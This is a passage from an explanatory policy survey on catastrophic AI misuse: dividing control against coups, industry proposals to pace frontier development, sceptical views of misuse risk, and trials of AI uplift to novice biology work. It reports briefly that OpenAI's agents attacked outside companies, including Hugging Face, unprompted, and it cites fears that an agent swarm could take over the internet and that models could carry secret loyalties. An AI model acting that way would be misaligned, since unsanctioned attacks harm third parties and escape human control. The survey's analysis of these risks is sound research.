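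### The case for distributed control

People who hold this view want to prevent anyone from gaining the opportunity to seize power. Forethought argues that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would seize power if it became easy but would not spend years removing obstacles. It also thinks even powerful people have reason to support safeguards now, while nobody knows who would benefit from a coup.

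It recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers and ensure that no single person can command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Auditors would have access to training data and model internals so they could check AI systems for secret loyalties. Developers would train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert such loyalties, and would log how their own staff used the systems.

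Forethought would have developers make skills such as strategy and persuasion public where possible, give strong hacking tools to defenders first, and keep weapons research under government oversight. If a capability was too dangerous to publish, the developer would share it with its board, many of its employees, outside auditors and legislators from more than one party. This plan is compatible with keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, as long as the group with access is large and varied enough for its members to check one another.

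Dividing control among several bodies helps only if they can act independently. Suppose a country could reverse a seizure of power through its courts or legislature, each with help from AI company A, or through its army with help from company B. Anyone who controlled both companies could block all three routes. If the army then switched to company A, controlling that company alone would be enough, although the country would still have all three bodies. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* treats this as a hitting-set problem. Each route depends on a group of parties, and a hitting set contains at least one member of every group. The size of the smallest hitting set is the minimum number of parties a plotter would have to control to block every route.

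Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to change the technology as well as the institutions. In *d/acc* (2025) he calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions. He argues that when attack is easier than defence, people eventually accept a protector who then stays in charge. On this view, better defences would make both attacks and dictatorship less likely.

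Buterin objects to Bostrom's surveillance system because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and points out that governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. But he admits that defensive technology may arrive too late if AI advances quickly. In that case he would start by making users, developers and others in the supply chain liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. This would centralise enormous power, but the bodies could not exempt a favoured user without approving every chip.

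Forethought acknowledges that distributing control also has drawbacks, since a single national project might reduce racing, spend more on safety and protect its models better against theft. It still recommends against centralising development unless other risks make it necessary.

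## The view that racing is the root problem, and the reply that the lead must be kept

Many of the people who build the most capable AI think the main problem is how hard they are competing to build it. They argue that each company accepts risks it would avoid if it had no rivals, so the way to reduce the other dangers, including misuse, is to slow the pace. Their opponents reply that somebody will build these systems anyway, that who does it first matters most, and that careless or hostile developers will catch up if careful ones slow down.

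### What the companies and their employees ask for

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They argue that the world may need more time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They don't ask for a slowdown now, but Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want to be able to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes that the letter doesn't define these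 tools.

The letter is mainly about losing control of AI, but some signatories also had misuse in mind. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that new models would soon raise the stakes of both risks every couple of weeks, and that international competition would leave less and less margin for error.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter and went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

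He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

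*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The law might also let the government block training or releases. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that companies can build it safely.

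On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and credit competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

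### Why companies rarely slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100. If both are careful, or both rush, each gets 50. If only one rushes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. But each company that rushes makes a disaster more likely, which costs both companies an average of 5 each.

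If its rival is careful, a company gets 50 by being careful and 75 by rushing. If its rival rushes, it gets 15 by being careful and 40 by rushing. A company does better by rushing in either case, so both rush and get 40, although each would get 50 if both were careful. Neither company counts the harm to the rest of the world.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the letter because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. That knowledge could get negotiations started. But in the example, each company would still gain by breaking an agreement, even if it knew that its rival sincerely wanted to slow down, so someone would have to enforce the agreement.

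Companies sometimes slow down unilaterally. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this hurt its competitive position. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

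Amodei also thinks competition can make companies safer, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. If this effect is strong enough, a company loses less by being careful than the example assumes. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

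### How a waiting period would work

The most specific part of Amodei's plan is that a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait has little effect while each generation takes many months to build, but it would matter much more if AI made each generation quicker to build than the last.

Suppose one generation takes 120 days to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Any number of generations would then fit into 240 days. A wait between generations would prevent this, because each new generation would add at least the length of the wait to the total.

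| Wait between generations | Time to build six generations |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| 14 days | 10 months |
| 60 days | 18 months |
| 90 days | 23 months |

The table overstates the delay, because developers would keep working with their older models during each wait. They might also argue about whether a new model was enough of an advance to count.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait for its own models. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days he recommends as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and rivals.

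Some researchers doubt that there is any runaway progress to prevent. One sceptic said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (June 2026) that Anthropic's growing use of AI to write its code showed only that the technology was helpful. That objection is weaker now, because the evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

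### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports from an Axios column. He means that an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. A large company might welcome audits that its smaller rivals couldn't afford, and a limit on the speed of development tends to protect whoever is ahead when it begins. The Axios column, VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), accepts the companies' fears as sincere, but Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may just want to block new competitors.

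In September, Sacks had already told the companies to slow down on their own and ask for nothing in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thinks AI companies should face product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a product, instead of a system of government approval. But if the letter's signatories are right about competition, Sacks is asking each company to take the 15 in the example while its rival takes 75. Liability would help by making a company pay for more of the harm it causes, but no company could cover the damage from a pandemic.

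Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. He says following the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Lawfare, a legal publication, also notes that he repeatedly argues for lighter rules for smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. But this wouldn't help a small company about to reach the frontier, the kind of competitor a leading company has most reason to fear.

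Rules written by AI companies could favour Anthropic even if Amodei is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

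### The case for keeping the lead

The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes a contest for global dominance in AI, in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. It mainly recommends removing regulations, building data centres faster, exporting American AI to allies and enforcing chip export controls more strictly. It also calls for government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and for screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. In this view, the United States can deal with misuse while moving as fast as possible, and falling behind would be the greater danger.

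Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier argument for keeping the lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, so an authoritarian state that built it first could dominate everyone else. He also argued that a lead allows time for safety work. A country two years ahead could spend six months fixing a dangerous flaw and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would fall behind if it did the same. He wanted AI companies to protect their secrets far better, because a rival that stole them would catch up.

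Amodei agrees with much of this. In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered in January, he wrote that China was several years behind the United States in mass-producing frontier chips, and that there was no reason to help it catch up. According to Willison (2026), he has also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He wants US companies to go more slowly, and he wants to hold China back so that they can do so without losing their lead.

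A country can increase its lead by moving faster or by slowing its rivals. Moving faster uses up the time the lead was supposed to provide for safety work. Slowing rivals through export controls and better security avoids this problem, but a rival may then build its own chips or trust the other side less.

### How close the rivals are

The *Singapore Consensus* estimates that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, which creates a difficulty for Amodei. If leading companies slowed down for a year or two while other developers kept the same pace, those developers could catch up before the slowdown ended. They might then release equally capable models with weaker safeguards, or publish the weights.

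The followers might not keep the same pace, however. If they depend on distillation and copying published methods, they would slow down when the leaders did. A shortage of chips could also hold them back more as training became more expensive. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. This is easier to accept if one measures the lead by chip production rather than by the latest models.

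### Whether anyone could check an agreement

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and a voluntary White House accord encourages similar steps across the industry. Embedded evaluators could make an agreement between US companies workable, though Amodei notes that some forms of coordination would be legal only with the government's help.

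An agreement with China would be harder to verify. Aschenbrenner thought any such deal would be very unstable, because each side would fear the other was about to break it and gain a decisive advantage. Amodei hopes for coordination with authoritarian governments, but only to the extent possible. The United States and China have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline can't show whether either side is secretly training a more powerful model.

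Inspectors can take some time to catch cheating, as long as they leave the other side enough time to respond. If a cheater needed a year of secret work to gain a decisive advantage, inspectors who noticed after three months would leave nine months for a response. If AI shortened that year to two months, the same inspectors would be too late. This is a reason to negotiate early. Mowshowitz makes a similar case for laying the groundwork before anyone needs it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

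### Whether the leader would use its lead for safety

The argument that a lead gives time for safety work assumes that the leader would use the time that way. A country's lead doesn't automatically allow its companies to slow down. If the United States were nine months ahead of China but its two best companies were only a few weeks apart, neither company could use those nine months for safety work without losing to the other. The government would have to make both slow down, or the two would have to agree to do so. People who want to keep the lead for the sake of safety therefore need some of the domestic rules that Sacks opposes. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the most advanced work, which would avoid this problem but increase the danger of a coup.

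The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies will accept some delay. But the pauses lasted weeks or months, and both companies still intend to build more capable systems. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing to its own disadvantage.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet. Governments that believe the winner will take everything have less patience for public debate about what AI should be for, and they may start racing because they think others already have. An actual race could make conflict between states more likely and lead developers to neglect safety. If someone won, a small group might hold too much power.

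The Cold War offers a precedent. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few long-range missiles, but the United States went on to deploy about a thousand of its own, and the Soviet Union then built up its forces too.

What companies and governments say about the race affects whether they can make a deal, although changing the language would not end the race, because they are already competing. People on both sides of the debate use the language of a race, including the letter's signatories. One signatory wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race" to persuade everyone to slow down together, while the Action Plan's promise to win gives other governments a reason to speed up. Amodei sends a mixed message by asking for cooperation with China while insisting that authoritarian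 states must not build powerful AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that the United States would share the benefits of a slowdown, and might prefer to keep racing.

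## The view that acute misuse risk is small and manageable

The arguments for restricting access, dividing control and slowing the race all depend on AI making a catastrophe much easier to cause. Sceptics doubt that it does, at least for pandemics and large cyberattacks. They accept that criminals and terrorists will use AI, as they use phones and search engines. But they argue that lack of knowledge rarely stops attackers, that AI adds little to what is already public, that defenders gain from AI too, and that nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster well enough to base policy on it. Someone can accept any one of these arguments without the others.

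### Skill, organisation and intent

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University argues that the main obstacle to making biological weapons is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people can't fully put into words. Since the 1980s, commentators have predicted that one new technology after another would put such weapons within anyone's reach. She thinks they have mistaken access to information for the ability to use it.

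Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at an institute in Russia designed it, then sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce it. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took three additional years of testing. The staff were professionals backed by a superpower, whereas a terrorist group with a chatbot would have the instructions but not the designers' help.

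Some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not notice what they do differently from others. Some exists only within a team and is lost when the team splits up. A secret group would struggle to build either kind because it has to limit who works with whom. Making a weapon also involves several stages that require different skills, and failure at one can ruin the rest. Even the American and Soviet programmes sometimes failed to overcome contamination.

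Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo nerve gas attack, is the best-known case of terrorists trying to use biological weapons. In the early 1990s it had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It tried several times to kill people with biological agents, but there are no known deaths from those attempts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also cites it among programmes showing that the threat of discovery alone can disrupt the work, by leading a group to stop, move its equipment or destroy its stocks.

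Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI would have made the cult far deadlier. This depends on why its biological attacks failed. A capable model might have helped if the cult's scientists lacked good advice, but it would have helped less if they lacked hands-on experience, time and a well-run organisation. A single case can't settle this, and there are few others, because hardly anyone has both the skill and the wish to kill on this scale. Skill and intent do sometimes coincide. The FBI concluded that an experienced government scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

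*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. If one in a million of them made an attempt each year, as in the earlier example, there would be an attempt about once every 33 years. But if AI made ten times as many people capable, there would be one about every three years.

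The number of stages can also weaken the sceptics' argument. Suppose an attack has seven stages and a group has a 50% chance of completing each one. Its overall chance of success is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. A model that made only the first stage certain would double this, but one that helped at every stage and raised each chance to 70% would increase it about tenfold, to 8%.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that novices could use such coaching, because AI-generated instructions can contain serious errors that only an expert would notice. This objection weakens as models improve, and OpenAI's o3 has already outscored top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Her other point, that even correct instructions don't give anyone laboratory skills, should hold for longer. However, the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* warns that AI could erode this skills barrier as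 biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange argues that the tacit-knowledge barrier is ending. He also describes viruses designed with AI that infect only bacteria and outperformed natural ones in the laboratory. Although this is strong evidence of what AI can do for experts, it is weak evidence of what AI can do for novices.

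A controlled trial could refute the tacit-knowledge argument if novices with AI completed several linked stages of real laboratory work about as often as trained staff, while similar novices without AI failed. Higher scores on written tests would not refute it, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley already accepts that AI can supply information.

### What AI adds to the internet

Even an attacker who needs information can often find it without AI. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that the case against open-weight models should depend on their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models or existing technology such as web search. They adapted a method from computer security to assess this risk and tried it on the use of AI to find software flaws.

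| Step | What the analyst must establish | Their answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might do what | Hackers, small groups or states automate the search for flaws |
| Existing risk | How serious the threat is without open models | Attackers already have automated tools |
| Existing defences | What already protects people | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws |
| Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of successful malicious use |
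| Ease of defence | How defenders could respond | They can use the same models to find and fix flaws |
| Assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Defenders keep better access and invest in it, and the attack-defence balance does not change dramatically |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. But when they applied the same method to fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk and no good defence. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse, and found that six had left out or only partly covered some of the method's steps. They say these gaps leave the studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but don't make them wrong.

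Peppin and colleagues found similar gaps in the research on biological risk. In one early study, students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that AI would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but they had not checked what the students could have found online without a chatbot. RAND then randomly assigned 45 people to groups that had either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference in the quality of their plans. OpenAI studied 100 people, half with biology doctorates, and also found no significant improvement from using a model. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully add to the risk.

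The studies were small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%, a trial would need about 200 people in each group. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not rule out a meaningful improvement. The studies are also old. At a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022.

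Comparing a new model with the internet may also miss how people use the model. A search engine finds documents, but a model can combine them, explain them to a novice and point out problems the novice hadn't thought of. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also warns that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm an open-weight model will eventually cause, because users can retrain it.

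A more basic difficulty is that no planning exercise could detect a small change in the chance of a rare event. The bioterrorism estimate cited earlier implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so raising the annual chance of an epidemic by a tenth of a percentage point would mean 1,400 more expected deaths a year. A null result therefore can't show that the marginal risk is small in terms of expected deaths.

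The claim that AI adds little would be false if a large trial showed that people with AI and the internet did much better at the tasks that hold attackers back than people with the internet alone. An attack would also count against it if investigators showed that the attacker had depended on AI help that no other source could provide.

### Resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should concentrate on protecting likely targets instead of controlling models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because organisations take years to adapt. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*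 (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for this. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

People who hold this view argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. A person who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, and both may want the same text. Refusing such requests blocks useful work, but accepting them will sometimes help a criminal. Proponents would therefore place the main defences at later stages of an attack, using email filters, browser warnings and, for biology, checks on orders of synthetic DNA. These can work whichever model the attacker used, or if the attacker didn't use one.

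Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is software that automatically searches other programs for flaws. It has outperformed unaided humans for years and anyone can download it, yet it became a core defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, since 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites in the internet's early years. The response was to improve software and patch it faster, not to restrict access to computers.

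The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs but not of safety. By their account, Thompson (2026) argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI develops dangerous abilities even its makers don't foresee, so governments may need to stop companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, so restrictions achieve little unless governments use the short delay to strengthen defences.

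But defence can lag even when defenders have excellent tools. The number of known flaws waiting for a fix is roughly the number discovered per day multiplied by the average number of days a fix takes. An organisation that learns of 5 flaws a day and takes 60 days to fix each has about 300 open at any time. If AI raises discoveries to 50 a day and fixes still take 60 days, the organisation will have about 3,000 open flaws. To keep the total at 300, it would have to cut the average delay to six days. A large software company might manage that, but a small hospital probably couldn't.

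Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, expects smaller organisations to leave their systems unpatched for years, even if the largest companies secure theirs. He also argues that a single improvement in defence can't keep up with attacks that grow exponentially. For example, if attackers' capability doubled every six months, doubling the strength of defences once would offset only six months of that growth. He hopes that AI-driven defence will eventually restore the balance.

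Biological defences can also work poorly. The Federation of American Scientists cites BioWatch, a US programme to detect biological attacks on cities. Naturally occurring microbes often set off false alarms, which undermined trust in the programme. Participants in the federation's roundtable favoured several layers of protection, including safeguards on AI models, because any one layer might fail.

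Narayanan and Kapoor agree that schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences, and want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of their systems. They also concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. This is a serious problem for their position, because even a manageable risk may go unmanaged if governments don't pay for this testing.

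Kapoor and Narayanan have also become less confident about cyberattacks. In 2025 they wrote that restricting AI's ability to find software flaws would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changed. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in this field. They now think it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance, and call for urgent action to help defenders.

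The clearest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be rising losses at well-defended organisations that had the same AI models as their attackers. Damage to hospitals running old software would not be enough, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect that too if nobody invests in defence. In biology, the equivalent would be an attacker who used AI to get past well-run checks on materials and DNA orders.

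### Estimates of events that have never happened

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to basing public policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Much of their argument also applies to catastrophic misuse. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as a car insurer does, or with a reliable model of the process, as astronomers do for asteroids. Neither exists for extinction by AI, so policymakers have only the forecaster's judgement and track record.

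A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is little evidence that their estimates of very rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1%. The second forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, by less than a percentage point. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better.

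In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or forecast it. But the forecasters whom the institute later asked about epidemics underestimated how fast AI would improve, so estimates of AI risk may also be too low.

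Estimates of misuse rest on somewhat better evidence, because cybercrime provides many past cases and researchers can safely test parts of a biological attack chain. The objection is strongest against the last step of the estimate, converting those results into a probability of mass death. It would be much weaker if separate groups using different methods reached similar figures, and if their forecasts of trial results and yearly incident counts kept proving accurate. Agreement alone would not be enough, since the forecasters might share the same biases.

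Governments still have to decide what to do, and doing nothing also depends on a judgement about the risk. One reader of the essay pointed out that if forecasts are this unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI would make things worse. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader replied that policies should also help if the risk is high.

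A rough estimate can be enough for some decisions. Suppose a measure would halve the annual chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, and a government values each life at $1 million. The measure is worthwhile at $20 million a year if the annual chance exceeds 0.004%, and at $1 billion a year if it exceeds 0.2%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's laboratory study, the median forecast was 0.3% and the 25th percentile was 0.005%. A $20 million measure would be worthwhile at either figure, but a $1 billion measure would be worthwhile only at the median.

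## How much AI raises the risk of a biological catastrophe

Several research groups have tested whether AI gives people laboratory skill as well as information. Calculating the chance of an epidemic from their results also requires estimates of how many people would try to cause one, how many the authorities would stop, and how often a released virus would spread.

### The largest laboratory trial

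*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. It involved 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

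The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were mostly small. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group also got further before failing, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps a larger share of them got through.

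Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models might have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less successful to more than twice as successful. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

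The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise in the success rate from about 19% to 40%, and a panel of experts and superforecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against a very large effect in novices, but not against a moderate one.

### Why AI helped so little

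One possible explanation is that the work requires tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

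But the AI models also gave a lot of bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The reanalysis covered one task, choosing the right materials and method, which participants could do entirely on a computer before any laboratory work.

In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, but only 29 had a workable plan. The laboratory notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Twelve of the 29 completed the task, a success rate of 41%. The original analysis gave a rate of 21% because it counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, although many had requested several materials of which only some were right. The lower rate made it look as if most people had known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

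If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. But this was the only task on which the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group, so a much smaller improvement would have put the AI group ahead.

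Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This weakens the trial as evidence about current AI, but it doesn't show that the tacit-knowledge argument is wrong, because more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed.

### Tests on computers and smaller studies

AI helps novices much more when they only have to answer questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and just over 17% for people with AI, or about three and a half times as high. They describe people with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance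 of success divided by the chance of failure.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, though the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On most benchmarks, the best AI model working alone did better than the novices using AI, which suggests that the novices often failed to recognise or accept good answers.

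AI made no clear difference on one of the eight benchmarks, for which the researchers had given both groups the scientific paper with the key information. Much of AI's benefit on the other benchmarks may therefore come from helping people find the right source, although a single benchmark is weak evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a similar result for planning. Non-experts who used AI to write instructions for a laboratory procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set, compared with people who used only the internet. The best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about failed experiments. The institute also reports that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used AI more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no figures, and the people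 who used AI more may have been more determined.

The results of a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States were more favourable to AI than those of Active Site's trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The paper reports that three people in the group without AI had succeeded after a second attempt, but its counts add up to two.

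The table puts the four comparisons on the same scale. An odds ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference.

| Study | Task | People | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 153 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 3.0 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | One laboratory task, first attempt | 10 | 6.0 | 0.4 to about 100 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Questions and problems on a computer | 57 | 4.2 | 2.6 to 6.9 |
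| UK AI Security Institute | Writing a feasible procedure | not stated | 4.7 | 2.8 to 7.9 |

The two studies done on paper or a computer found a clear benefit from AI, but the two laboratory studies did not. These results are compatible if AI mainly improves people's knowledge and planning, and laboratory work remains a separate obstacle. All four studies tested novices, but Hong and colleagues suggest that experts could benefit more from the same model because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next.

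### From uplift to epidemics

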